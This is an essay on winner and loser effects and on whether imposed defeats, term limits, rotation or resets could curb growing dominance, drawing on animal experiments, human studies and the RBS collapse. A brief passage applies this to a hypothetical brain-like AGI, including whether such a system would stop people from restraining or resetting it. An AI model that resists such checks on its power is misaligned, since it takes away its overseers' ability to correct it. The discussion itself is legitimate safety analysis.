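# Defeats, term limits and rotation out of power as brakes on growing dominance

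## How success feeds dominance and where it could be interrupted

Winning tends to make animals and people more willing to compete again, and holding power seems to make some leaders more confident, more reckless and less open to correction. Several old institutions counter this by limiting winners. The United States bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, some offices pass to a new holder on a fixed date, and boxers spar with partners who can beat them. Whether deliberate losses can stop dominance from growing is a question for biology and politics. It also matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, because such a system might learn in much the same way as the human brain.

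The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) is a well-documented case of success before a reckless decision. In 2000 RBS bought another British bank, NatWest, in a hostile takeover, so it could not inspect NatWest's books first. Nearly all the surprises that followed were pleasant. Observers called the deal a masterstroke and credited the chief executive, Fred Goodwin, with exceptional skill. By 2007 RBS had climbed from outside the world's top twenty banks to ninth by market value. That year it led a bid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, in another hostile and far more complex deal. The information ABN AMRO handed over in April amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS's seventeen directors met often to discuss the bid, and none proposed dropping it. RBS failed in October 2008, and the British government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse.

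These details come from *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the official inquiry by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator. Its investigators thought critics could reasonably call the bid a gamble, and that the NatWest success may have made the board overconfident. Johnny Cameron, a senior RBS executive, told them that the pleasant surprises had "lulled us into a sense of complacency". Overconfidence was not the only cause. Goodwin's bonus depended heavily on profit growth, and the bank's advisers earned most of their fee only if the deal went through. Goodwin had also warned the directors that ABN AMRO would be harder than earlier purchases.

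The pattern extends beyond RBS. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, Billett and Qian (2008) traced the takeovers that individual chief executives made over their careers. On average, the buyer's share price did not change on news of a chief executive's first deal but fell on news of later ones. Executives whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their shareholders still lost money on the later deals.

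### The feedback loop

A win raises the winner's confidence and drive, so the winner enters more contests, tries harder, wins more often and grows more confident still. *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects* (Perkes and Laskowski, 2025) describes this loop in animals, which spend more time and energy on fights they expect to win and so become more likely to win them. Hormones may add to the effect, since victory brings hormonal changes that increase the motivation to compete, according to the book chapter *Winner and Loser Effects*.

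Biologists call it the winner effect when a past win raises the chance of starting or winning the next contest, and the loser effect when a past loss lowers that chance. Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Winner and loser effects*, pooled 168 measurements from arachnids, insects, crustaceans, fishes, reptiles and mammals. Earlier winners won about two-thirds of their later fights, and earlier losers lost about two-thirds of theirs. Such results could arise simply because the stronger animal wins both times. Experimenters can guard against this by choosing at random which animals win first, and Yan and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that did so and those that left the first result to the animals.

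People show something similar, at least in the laboratory. Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, randomly assigned players of a shooting video game to win or lose a first phase, and the winners did significantly better in the second. This difference alone does not show whether winning improved performance or losing worsened it. Doing better at a video game is also quite different from domineering behaviour in high office.

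Perkes and Laskowski distinguish three ways one result could affect the next. Winning might change the winner's real ability, directly change the rules that govern its behaviour, or change an internal estimate that guides its behaviour, such as its idea of its own strength. Designing a brake requires knowing which of these is at work. The NatWest deal certainly made RBS a much larger bank, and it seems to have increased the bank's self-belief. A humbling experience might have reduced that self-belief, but it would not have made the bank smaller.

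### A simple learning rule

A standard formula for learning from experience captures the part of the loop that runs through expectation:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

Here V is the competitor's expected chance of winning, and r is the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The prediction error, r − V, is the difference between the result and the expectation. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new expectation.

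If a competitor starts with V at 0.5 and a at 0.2, V rises to 0.6 after one win, 0.68 after two and about 0.84 after five in a row. Each win adds less than the one before because it is less of a surprise. A loss at that point is a large surprise and lowers V to 0.67, whereas another win would have added only 0.03. But three more wins would nearly restore the old level, so outsiders would have to keep arranging losses to hold V down. If they arranged a loss in three contests out of ten, V would hover around 0.7, where the increases from wins and the decreases from losses balance.

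Winning makes further wins more likely once V affects effort. In Perkes and Laskowski's model, an animal's effort equals V, its estimated chance of winning, and its performance is a weighted sum of size (70 per cent) and effort (30 per cent). An animal of middling size, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, performs at 0.50 if its effort is also 0.5. Five straight wins would raise its effort to 0.84 and its performance to 0.60, with no change in size.

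Real learners may not follow such a simple rule. Perkes and Laskowski propose Bayesian updating instead, in which an animal holds a range of beliefs about its own ability and reweighs them after each contest by how well each predicted the result. The two accounts differ greatly on the effect of an imposed defeat. Under the simple rule, fifty straight wins raise V almost to 1, and one loss lowers it to 0.8. A Bayesian learner that began with no idea of its chances would put them at 0.98 after fifty wins and at 0.96 after the loss. If long-serving winners are more like the Bayesian, one defeat will barely reduce their confidence. A Bayesian learner would also learn little from losing to a far stronger opponent, since it would have expected to lose.

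Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, use actor-critic learning, a more elaborate relative of the simple rule. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, the actor sets how likely the animal is to attack or submit, and prediction errors adjust both. Winner and loser effects arise in their simulations because animals apply some of what they learn from one opponent to opponents they have never met. Their work is theoretical, although they cite neuroscience to support the idea that dominance relations develop through roughly this kind of learning.

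The same family of algorithms appears in speculation about AGI. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that would learn as many neuroscientists think the human brain does, from a built-in reward function, a fixed specification of what is good or bad for the learner. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote a series of essays, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, on how people could use such a system safely. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he expects it to differ from every known algorithm but to have much in common with actor-critic learning in the respects that matter for safety. Whether such an AGI became domineering would depend on what its reward function rewarded, and in particular on whether its designers copied the human social drives that Byrnes has tried to describe.

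### Dominance, prestige and hubris

Dominance is priority over others gained by force, threat or intimidation. Prestige is standing that others grant freely, usually to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. In *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, Tracy and Witkower (2026) treat the two as effective and largely independent routes to high rank. According to *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that dominance is common across social species and that prestige is unique to humans. The evidence for the distinction is mainly behavioural. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) reports that almost no brain-imaging study of people separates freely given deference from rank in general.

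Dominance and prestige can be hard to tell apart in a real leader. Goodwin's reputation after NatWest was prestige. In 2003 and 2004 the Financial Services Authority also saw a risk in what it perceived as his dominance at the bank, yet directors later gave its investigators no evidence that they had felt bullied. A good brake would limit a leader's ability to intimidate without reducing earned respect, but a defeat can reduce both.

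Hubris syndrome is David Owen's name for a pattern of overconfidence, recklessness and contempt that some people acquire while holding power. Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, began to define it in 2006 and proposed criteria for it in 2009 with the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson. Owen (2010) lists all fourteen criteria in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, including contempt for advice, a belief in answering only to History or God, identifying oneself with the nation or organisation, loss of contact with reality, and failures caused by neglecting the details of policy. Owen holds that the syndrome tends to fade as a person loses power. Selten (2023) explains in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems* that a person must meet at least three of the criteria to qualify, including at least one of the five that appear in no other diagnosis.

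No official classification of mental disorders includes hubris syndrome. Selten, a psychiatrist who would like it to be included, concedes that the proposal has stirred little debate in the profession. He knows of no study that has systematically followed the course of the syndrome, and he doubts that people who have it would cooperate with one. *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome*, on Lord Owen's website, quotes the psychiatrist Gerald Russell, who welcomed the work but thought the description might need refinement first.

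Diagnosing hubris from biography is also risky. Franklin Roosevelt won 61 per cent of the vote in 1936 and a few months later asked Congress for the power to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court. The Senate, where his own party held 76 seats, rejected the bill by 70 votes to 20. Smithsonian magazine's *When Franklin Roosevelt Clashed With the Supreme Court—and Lost* recounts that the Court had already struck down the two main recovery programmes of his first term and that the attorney general was looking for a remedy well before the election, although many people put the blunder down to hubris after the landslide. Owen judges that Roosevelt had many hubristic traits but never developed the syndrome.

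### Six devices

Outsiders could try to interrupt the loop with any of six devices.

| Device | What outsiders do | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed defeat | Arrange a loss for someone who would otherwise have won | The outcome: r becomes 0 instead of 1 |
| Removal | Take the position itself away | The means of winning |
| Term limit | Fix in advance when the holder must leave, whatever the holder's record | The means of winning, on a known date |
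| Rotation | Pass one office among several holders in turn | The position, which the holders share over time |
| Practice loss | Let the person lose in play, sparring or exercises | The outcome, at low stakes, with rank and resources untouched |
| Reset | Erase some of what the agent has learned | V itself, which returns to an earlier value |

The Senate's vote against Roosevelt was a defeat but not an imposed one, because the senators who voted the bill down opposed it. It would have been imposed if they had wanted the bill but rejected it to teach the president a lesson.

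Removal works differently because it may leave a leader's V unchanged. The public is then safer only because that leader no longer commands anything. This is perhaps even more true of term limits, since the holder has known the departure date for years and, on the simple rule, leaving should produce little or no prediction error. Rotation also leaves less time to build up a run of wins, because each turn in office is short.

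Practice losses depend on the generalisation that Leimar and Bshary describe. Without it, a champion might learn only that sparring partners sometimes win, and nothing about title fights. A reset doesn't depend on learning. Nobody knows how to reset a person, but resetting software could be as simple as restoring an earlier saved copy.

### The case for such brakes

Some students of hubris already recommend devices of this kind. Owen and Davidson, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, saw the most immediate hope in political arrangements such as the two-term limit on American presidents. Selten goes further and wants a worldwide ban on leaders who hold power for more than eight years. Extended to AGI, the argument for such brakes needs five premises:

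1. Success raises the drive to dominate.
2. Defeat or loss of position lowers it.
3. Outsiders can supply losses on a schedule.
4. The holder does not prevent this.
5. The same holds for a humanlike AGI.

The evidence on winner effects and on repeat acquirers is good enough to accept the first premise, though it is stronger for fighting animals than for heads of government. The other four premises remain open. The second does not follow from the first, because a beaten leader might come back resentful instead of humbled. Even if the second premise is false, term limits and rotation could still do some good, because they remove the leader from office. Imposed defeats and practice losses don't have that benefit.

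The third and fourth premises are in tension in practice. A brake is most needed when someone has been winning for a long time, but by then few people may be able or willing to make that person lose. RBS's directors had the formal power to stop the ABN AMRO bid and never tried to use it. The fifth premise is open to every doubt about the other four. It also raises a doubt about design, because it assumes an AGI whose drives respond to winning and losing as human drives do.

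## What an imposed defeat does to a dominant animal

It is easiest to test whether defeat lowers the drive to dominate in animals, because an experimenter can decide which one loses. Most of these experiments use animals with no particular record of winning and measure how one loss affects the next fight. A few make the top-ranked animal in an established group lose, sometimes dozens of times, to animals it used to beat.

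### How strong the loser effect is

On the averages that Yan and colleagues found, a win gave an animal a two-thirds chance of winning an otherwise even contest, and a loss gave it a two-thirds chance of losing one. These are odds of 2 to 1 in its favour and 2 to 1 against, so one defeat should roughly cancel one victory.

The older view gave more weight to losing than to winning. Lerena, Antunes and Taborsky (2021), in *The interplay between winner–loser effects and social rank in cooperatively breeding vertebrates*, write that loser effects are generally stronger and longer lasting, and cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Rutte and colleagues. It found that a win nearly doubled an animal's chance of winning the next contest, while a loss cut the chance more than fivefold. These figures only make sense as odds, since doubling an even chance would make victory certain. Read that way, the figure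 for winners agrees with the newer one, but previous losers would lose more than five in six of their next fights. The older view also fits a stickleback experiment described in *How 'winner and loser effects' impact social rank in animals—and humans*, in which 65 per cent of winners won their second match and every loser lost again.

The newer averages measure how strong the effects are but not how long they last. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* (2025) still describes loser effects as typically longer lasting than winner effects. It also mentions an exception, the olive fruit fly, which becomes more likely to win after recent losses. For anyone designing a brake, duration probably matters more than strength, because a defeat whose effect wore off overnight would have to be repeated every day.

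Lerena and colleagues expected a dominant animal to react more strongly to defeat than the average one, because it has more to lose. They tested 18 fish of a species from Lake Tanganyika that lives in groups ranked by size. Each fish spent a day and a half with a much smaller companion, which made it dominant, or with a much larger one, which made it subordinate. It then fought over a shelter with a slightly larger or slightly smaller opponent, and an hour later it met a new opponent of its own size. Dominant fish that had lost the first fight lost 9 of 13 contests with the new opponent, and subordinate fish that had lost the first fight lost 10 of 17. Rank made no statistically significant difference to the winner or loser effect, but the dominant fish had held their rank for only a day and a half, over one small companion.

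It can be hard to arrange the result of a fight. In the same experiment, the researchers gave the intended winner a size advantage of two or three millimetres, but the smaller fish still won 18 of the 72 fights. A larger advantage would have made the result more reliable, but they feared that the smaller fish would then give way without a contest.

### Forty forced losses

Fan, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss*, avoided this difficulty by rigging the contest. They used the tube test, in which two mice enter a narrow transparent tube from opposite ends. The mice can't pass each other, so one has to back out, and that mouse loses. The researchers housed male mice in groups of four and tested every pair daily. Once all four had held the same ranks for at least four days, the researchers began making the top-ranked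 mouse lose.

Researchers blocked the tube behind the top mouse's opponent. The opponent, a subordinate that would normally have retreated, could only get out by going forward, so it pushed until the top mouse left the tube. The top mouse lost this way ten times a day for four days, to all three of its cagemates in turn. It resisted at first, but a force meter attached to the blocker recorded less and less resistance as the days went by, and by the end the top mouse pushed less often and retreated more.

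On the fifth day the researchers removed the blocker and ran ordinary contests. The former top mice had fallen in rank, most of them to the bottom, and did not regain their position. They lost even though their cagemates were now free to retreat.

Two further tests showed that the forced losses also affected how the former leaders behaved outside the tube and against new opponents. In the first, the researchers put all four cagemates in a box with a floor chilled to 0 °C and one heated nest, five centimetres across, with room for a single adult. Before the forced losses, the mice that won in the tube also tended to hold the nest for longest. Afterwards, the former leaders held it for less time. In the second test, the former leaders met mice from other cages, which had never beaten them, and won less often than before. Top mice that had instead walked through an empty tube forty times showed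 no change in either test.

In the home cage the former leaders spent more time alone, and cagemates chased them more. Fighting did not increase significantly.

This is close to what a designer of imposed defeats would hope for. The losses lowered the animal's standing, and the effect carried over to other opponents and another kind of contest. But it took forty losses in four days, and the experimenters controlled the whole setting. They also measured how readily a mouse yields, and a mouse that yields more would not necessarily treat weaker animals better if it were dominant.

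In *Perturbations in the microbiota-gut-brain axis shaped by social status loss*, a second laboratory (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure on 13 dominant mice and demoted 10. It also tried the procedure on seven dominant mice after killing most of their gut bacteria with antibiotics, and only two lost their dominance. From the second day, the treated mice pushed harder and held out longer than untreated ones. Seven animals are too few to settle much about gut bacteria. But the procedure fails on some individuals even under complete experimental control, and an animal's physical condition seems to affect how well it works.

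### Expected and unexpected losses

The forced losses also made the mice appear depressed. Fan and colleagues timed how long each mouse floated in a cylinder of water without trying to escape, a common if indirect measure of despair in rodents. They also offered the mice plain water and sugar water, since depressed animals are thought to be less interested in sugar. The forced losers floated longer and showed less preference for sugar than mice that had never been through the procedure, and they still floated longer 14 days after the losses ended. They moved about an open space as much as other mice did, so exhaustion is an unlikely explanation. Low rank doesn't explain it either, because in settled cages the bottom mice scored no worse than the top ones.

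Fan and colleagues used several controls to find out what had caused the depressive-like signs. One group was top mice that had already learned to lose to stronger top mice from other cages, and another was bottom-ranked mice, which were used to losing to their cagemates. Both groups lost ten times a day for four days, and neither developed the signs. A mechanical stopper, instead of an opponent, forced eight other mice out of the tube, and they didn't develop the signs either.

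The researchers conclude that the harm comes from losing unexpectedly. A top mouse expects to beat its subordinates, so losing to them produces a large negative prediction error, which a mouse that expects to lose doesn't get. They argue that a mouse that meets a stopper has no expectation about the outcome.

Brain recordings support this account. The lateral habenula is a small region that becomes active when something unpleasant happens or an expected reward fails to arrive. In forced losers, it responded strongly when a former subordinate pushed them and again when they left the tube. In mice used to losing, pushes produced no such response and leaving the tube produced a much smaller one. The response to pushes shrank over the four days, as a prediction error should when the learner adjusts. The response to leaving the tube did not shrink, which is harder to explain because, under the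 simple rule, hardly any surprise should remain after forty losses.

The controls also differed from the forced losers in more than whether they expected to lose. Forced losers struggled against weaker cagemates in a blocked tube, whereas mice accustomed to losing faced opponents they had already learned to avoid. Longer struggles were followed by more floating, so effort may contribute to the harm. In another test, which partly addresses this doubt, Fan and colleagues made mice of every rank lose to strangers and then confined each mouse in a particular chamber. The higher a mouse's rank, the more it later avoided that chamber. This suggests that losing was worse for mice used to winning, though there were only five mice at each rank.

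An expected loss may still lower a mouse's rank. The controls concern the depressive-like state, and a mouse could fall in rank without entering it. The top mice that had learned to lose to outsiders still beat their own cagemates, at least when the main series of losses began. But other researchers have found that losses outside the cage lower rank inside it, and Lerena and colleagues report that a defeat outside the flock can lower a chicken's rank within it.

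The expectation account still poses a problem for scheduled defeats, such as the end of a fixed term. Because the holder of the position can see the defeat coming, it could do less harm, but the holder might also learn less from it.

The demotion could be reversed. Fan and colleagues took mice that had been through forty forced losses and used light to stimulate part of the prefrontal cortex, a region whose activity favours winning, while the mice competed in the tube. After ten wins with this help, most had regained their old rank and their depressive-like signs had eased. The same stimulation in the home cage, where there was no contest to win, changed neither. Former leaders are unlikely to receive such stimulation, but the result suggests that using defeat as a brake on dominance would also require preventing a quick return to winning.

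### When the loser effect weakens and the winner effect does not

The clearest evidence on losses to outsiders comes from a study in *iScience* by Mao-Ting Hsu, Jeffery Wickens and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. As the institute describes in *The loser's brain*, the researchers used the tube test to rank male mice within their home cages, then matched dominant mice against dominant mice from other cages, and subordinates against subordinates. They did not block the tube. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Social Brain*, dominant mice that lost these matches then fell in rank at home, while subordinate mice that won rose.

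A dominant mouse can therefore lose standing at home after being beaten fairly by an equal elsewhere. Fan's mice that were used to losing outside behaved differently, for reasons that aren't clear. They may have learned to treat a few dominant outsiders as exceptions. A mouse that meets an unfamiliar equal has less reason to treat it as an exception, and the defeat is also less predictable.

Hsu and colleagues then destroyed the cholinergic interneurons, one type of cell, in the dorsomedial striatum, a brain region that helps animals adapt their decisions to circumstances. Dominant mice with this damage lost less rank in their home cage after being defeated outside it. The winner effect did not change. The mice could also still form a hierarchy. Hsu's thesis, *Cholinergic Interneurons of the Dorsomedial Striatum Mediate Winner-Loser Effects on Social Hierarchy*, reports that damaged mice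 from different cages still settled which of them ranked higher.

The researchers suggest that the winner effect is a form of reward learning and that the loser effect has more to do with making decisions in different contexts, but this is an interpretation of one lesion in male mice. The separation matters more here, because it means an animal could still respond fully to wins while barely responding to losses. The simple learning rule can't describe such an animal, since it applies the same rate to both. If losses counted only a quarter as much as wins, arranging a loss in three contests out of ten would hold the animal's expected success at about 0.9, against 0.7 with equal rates.

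Hsu's lesion was surgical, and there is no evidence that long success does the same to a healthy brain. But anyone relying on defeats as a brake would need to check that the individual still learns from them. Seeing that it responds to wins would not be enough.

### What lost rank does to the body

Some of the gains that come with rank are physical. Setchell and Dixson (2001), in *Changes in the Secondary Sexual Adornments of Male Mandrills (Mandrillus sphinx)*, followed two groups of mandrills, large African monkeys, in forested enclosures in Gabon as males rose and fell in rank. In the four males that became alpha, the top-ranking male of a group, the testicles grew, testosterone rose, and the red skin on the face and genitals became redder. Their chest glands secreted more scent, and their rumps grew fatter although their body mass did not increase. Setchell and Dixson saw no change in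 the blue skin.

Losing alpha status may reverse some of these changes, but the benefits of having been alpha fade more slowly. One alpha male mandrill fathered between 80 and 100 per cent of his group's young for three years, then 67 per cent in the first year after he lost the position and 25 per cent in the second.

Fish change faster. Researchers can bring down a dominant male cichlid by introducing a rival that takes over his territory. His bright colours soon fade, he behaves more submissively, and the stress hormone cortisol rises in his blood. *Social descent with territory loss causes rapid behavioral, endocrine and transcriptional changes* (Maruska, Becker and colleagues, 2013) compared the brains of falling and rising males. Falling and rising produced different patterns of activity in the regions that handle social behaviour. Like the mouse lesion, this suggests that losing does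 more than reverse the effects of winning.

Milewski and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in mice. They moved ranked males into new groups, where each had to establish his position again. Formerly dominant males had a larger rise in corticosterone, the rodents' main stress hormone, than formerly subordinate ones. Gene activity in their medial amygdala, a region central to social behaviour, also changed far more. Males that fell in rank had lower activity in genes that help make myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, whereas males that rose showed relatively few rapid changes. Some formerly dominant males kept their high status in the new group, so part of the stress may come from having to compete again rather than from losing rank.

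### Whether ranks return

A dominant animal might lose its position without an imposed defeat. Chase, Tovey and colleagues tested something close to this in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies* (2002). They let groups of four cichlid fish form a hierarchy, separated them for two weeks so they would forget one another, and then reunited each group. If rank reflected only size, strength or temperament, the old order should have returned.

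Nearly all the groups of four fish formed a clear order from top to bottom both before and after the interruption, but in only about a quarter of them did every fish return to its old place. Four fish can be ranked in 24 different ways, so chance alone would have restored the order in about 4 per cent of groups. Individual qualities evidently have some effect. But much of a top fish's position seems to come from the history of the group, and an interruption can be enough to change which fish holds it.

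Separation is a gentler brake on dominance than forty forced losses, and it doesn't require controlling the result of any contest. It is also less dependable, because a stronger fish may well become dominant again.

Neither method removes dominance from the group. When Chase's fish met again, they soon had a top fish, whether or not it was the old one. In Fan's cages, another mouse moved up as the leader fell, and the cagemates had just been winning for four days. An imposed defeat gives another animal a win, along with any winner effect. Anyone using defeats to restrain one leader would also have to watch the successor.

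### The cost

Fan's forced loss, the most thorough demotion in these experiments, also left the animals in a depressive-like state. Whether a gentler defeat could work as well depends on whether low mood is a side effect of losing or helps cause the drop in rank. According to the social competition hypothesis, an evolutionary account of depression, low mood makes a loser give way, which spares it further fights it would probably lose. Fan and colleagues tested this idea by using light to activate the lateral habenula in high-ranked mice during tube contests. The mice retreated more and lost to opponents they normally beat.

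But in another experiment, they silenced the lateral habenula while top mice went through the forced losses. These mice showed fewer depressive-like signs but still fell in rank, so a mouse can lose its place among its cagemates without the full depressive state. The state might still matter for whether the losses affect how a mouse fares against strangers and in other contests, which is the effect a brake on dominance most needs. Silencing the region in the home cage after each day's losses, rather than during them, gave no protection.

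High rank appears to make defeat more harmful. *Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice* (2025), a review, reports that high-ranking mice are usually more resilient but become especially prone to avoiding other mice after chronic social defeat, a harsher procedure in which an aggressive mouse attacks them over several days. *Social hierarchy shapes behavioral and transcriptional responses to chronic stress and ketamine* (2026) likewise finds that dominance worsens the effects of chronic stress in male mice. In Fan's experiment, mice that had held the top rank for longer showed more severe signs after the forced losses, but only as a tendency. A century ago, observers of farmyard hens noticed that low-ranking hens seemed mildly depressed, while top hens that lost their rank could decline until their lives were in danger. If this pattern holds generally, imposed defeats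 would do the most harm to the animals that most need restraining.

Stress need not cause lasting damage. In *Social instability is associated with an elevated stress response*, Maldonado-Chaparro, Dougherty and colleagues (2025) combined studies of vertebrates living in unstable groups and found that instability was associated with a stronger stress response but not with lower fitness (survival and reproduction). But living in an unstable group differs from an imposed defeat in many ways, and an animal can suffer without dying sooner or having fewer young.

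Treating the suffering that follows a defeat may weaken the defeat's effect as a brake on dominance. Fan and colleagues gave demoted mice a single injection of ketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant. Their depressive-like signs eased within an hour, and by the next day they had regained part of their lost rank, pushing more and retreating less. The same injection did not raise the rank of mice that had always been at the bottom.

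## Whether defeat humbles people or provokes them

People who lose can react in more ways than a mouse in a blocked tube, which can only push or retreat. Three reactions matter when defeat is meant to limit dominance. Losers may yield by competing less or deferring more, which is what anyone who imposes a defeat to restrain a leader hopes for. They may try again, perhaps at higher stakes. They may also retaliate against the winner, a critic or a subordinate. Most experiments on people measure only one of these reactions, usually in students and soon after the loss.

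### Whether losers yield

Smith and Dukas (2024) report two randomised trials in *Winner and loser effects in humans*. One is the shooting-game experiment in which earlier winners later outscored earlier losers. Its 219 players each believed they were facing another student, but the opponent was a program that the researchers had made weak for half the players and strong for the rest. The intended winners finished the first round about 21 eliminations ahead on average, and the intended losers about 20 behind. Everyone then played a medium-strength program, which they believed was a new person.

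In the other trial, 166 students answered questions about either easy or difficult passages of text. The researchers told those with the easy passages that they were in the top tenth of test takers, and those with the difficult ones that they were in the bottom tenth. All the students then read the same two new passages, and those who had been told they were in the top tenth did slightly better.

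Smith and Dukas give effect sizes of 0.25 for the game and 0.16 for the reading test. Their test statistics suggest larger gaps, about half a standard deviation for the game and a third for the reading test. They left out five players who were supposed to lose to the strong program but beat it. Removing good players from the losing group probably exaggerated the gap a little, but removing only five could not have produced all of it. The effect was about as large in women as in men.

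However, neither trial measured whether losers yielded, because everyone had to compete in the second round. A loser who then played worse might have been discouraged, but might also have been frustrated or distracted and just as keen to win.

Outside the laboratory, even the effect on performance can be hard to find. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* found little evidence that recent results affected players' next games in any consistent way, though a few individuals showed signs of an effect. The findings were almost the same whether the researchers counted the last game, the last five or the last ten. They also shuffled the order of each player's results a thousand times for 40 players, from fairly strong amateurs to grandmasters. Every player's estimated effect fell within the range that shuffling produced.

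Small effects could still exist, because detecting an advantage of about three percentage points in one player takes a very large number of games. The shuffled games were also bullet chess, where a game lasts a few minutes at most, so a single loss may not matter much. Results from other sports are mixed. Studies of judo and tennis suggest winner and loser effects but a study of football does not, according to Smith and Dukas's review *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*.

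Yielding may also be temporary. Smith and Dukas suggest that the loser effect can let an animal wait safely until the dominant individual weakens or dies. A beaten politician who stops challenging a rival could also be waiting for a better moment.

### What testosterone shows

Psychologists have often studied the effects of defeat by measuring testosterone. In his biosocial model of status, Allan Mazur proposed that testosterone rises in winners and makes them more dominant, and falls in losers and makes them more submissive. Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans*, pooled 60 comparisons of winners and losers involving more than 2,500 people. Testosterone rose more in winners than in losers, by 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for possible publication bias. The difference was 0.43 in contests outside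 the laboratory, many of them sporting events, and 0.08 in laboratory contests.

Almost all of the difference came from the winners, whose testosterone rose by about 8 per cent. The losers' fell by less than 1 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Denying someone a victory might therefore prevent a rise in testosterone, but defeat itself seems to change it very little. In contests that researchers had rigged, which most closely resemble an imposed defeat, winners and losers differed by only 0.03.

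Geniole and colleagues suggest that people may react more strongly outside the laboratory because they care more about the result. If so, rigged laboratory games understate the effect of a serious defeat. But athletes aren't randomly assigned to win or lose, and rising testosterone might help a person win. In *Testosterone Reactivity to Competition and Competitive Endurance in Men and Women*, Casto, Edwards and colleagues had 398 people compete to hold up a weight for as long as possible. Men whose testosterone rose more during the contest tended to hold out longer, especially if they won.

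Even a reliable fall in testosterone would be weak evidence of lasting humility. Researchers usually take the second sample within minutes of the contest, and Casto and colleagues describe the changes as relatively short-lived. These measurements don't show how the loser will treat people a month later. The direction of the change also varies between experiments. *The role of social status and testosterone in human conspicuous consumption* reports no visible effect of winning or losing on testosterone in 156 people. *Testosterone response to competition in males is unrelated to opponent familiarity* reports a rise in 18 men who were made to lose and no change in 18 winners.

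### Trying again

Some losers want another contest. In *Testosterone change after losing predicts the decision to compete again*, Mehta and Josephs (2006) had 64 men compete in pairs in a rigged contest. They took saliva samples just before it and 15 minutes afterwards, then asked each man whether he wanted to face the same opponent again. According to Medical Xpress' *Men's testosterone levels predict competitiveness* (2006), 70 per cent of losers whose testosterone rose chose a rematch, while 80 per cent of those whose testosterone fell declined one. Among winners, the change in testosterone was unrelated to the choice.

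Changes in testosterone did not differ on average between winners and losers. The level of the stress hormone cortisol before the contest better predicted whether a man's testosterone rose or fell, particularly among losers. The same defeat was therefore followed by withdrawal in some men and a fresh challenge in others, partly depending on the state they arrived in. But the percentages come from very few people, as Geniole and colleagues list only 27 losers from this experiment. The researchers also did not control the men's testosterone, so a wish for revenge could have raised it, rather than higher testosterone causing the wish.

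Later work has not produced a simple rule. Casto and colleagues describe a study in which men chose whether to compete again against a different opponent. This time, decisive winners were the only group in which a rise in testosterone predicted the choice to compete. One possible reason is that a loser could recover lost status by beating the same opponent but not by beating a new one.

A person's usual level of testosterone may matter in a different way from a sudden change. *The Social Endocrinology of Dominance*, by Mehta, Jones and Josephs, describes an experiment in which women with high testosterone chose to repeat a competitive task after winning and to avoid it after losing. Women with low testosterone showed no such difference. If high testosterone reflects a stronger drive for status, as these psychologists think, then defeat made the most status-driven women withdraw. That is encouraging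 for imposed defeats, but a person might avoid one task to protect their reputation rather than out of humility, and go on competing elsewhere.

Losing can also make people more ambitious. In an experiment by Buser (2014), participants competed in pairs, learned their scores and who had won, and then chose a performance target for a second round. A higher target could earn them more money, but anyone who missed the target earned nothing. Among people with the same first-round score, winning or losing depended on chance. Those who lost chose harder targets and then performed worse, so they missed them more often and earned less.

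The losers in Buser's study performed worse after losing, which would count as a loser effect by Smith and Dukas's measure, but they also became more ambitious. If defeat is supposed to act as a brake on dominance, this reaction may be worse than none, because a leader who responded the same way would take bigger gambles with less chance of success.

### Whether losing makes people aggressive

An ordinary defeat does not seem to make most people more aggressive. Ohio State University's *Winning Makes People More Aggressive Toward The Defeated* (2012) describes three experiments by the psychologist Brad Bushman and three French colleagues. In one, 103 American students looked for dollar signs among shapes flashed on a screen. The researchers told half of them that they had done better than a partner, who did not exist, and the other half that they had done worse. The students then played a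 reaction game in which the winner of each round could blast the other player with noise. Students told they had done better on the first task gave louder and longer blasts than those told they had done worse.

To test whether losers had held back for fear of punishment from a stronger opponent, the researchers repeated the experiment with 34 French students, telling them that the two tasks required different abilities. The result was the same. In another experiment, 72 students could add hot sauce and salt to the drink of a partner who they knew disliked such flavours. Some were told that a computer error had hidden the result of the first task. Winners added more than losers, but losers behaved about as aggressively as students who didn't know the result.

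Winning does not always make people more aggressive than losing. Carré, Campbell and colleagues (2013), in *Changes in testosterone mediate the effect of winning on subsequent aggressive behaviour*, had 237 students win or lose a rigged boxing or volleyball video game. The students then played for points with a supposed new partner who seemed to keep stealing from them, and they could take points from the partner in return. Winners and losers were about equally aggressive overall. In men, a rise in testosterone went with more aggression, in losers as much as in winners. Changes in testosterone accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in aggression among the men.

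Students in Bushman's experiments could hurt the person they had just beaten, whereas those in Carré and colleagues' experiments faced someone new. Losing by itself didn't provoke aggression in either set. But in the hot-sauce experiment, the only one with a neutral group, it didn't make people gentler than usual either. If that holds for leaders, the benefit of an imposed defeat would come from preventing a victory, and cancelling the contest would work about as well.

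### When a loss becomes an insult

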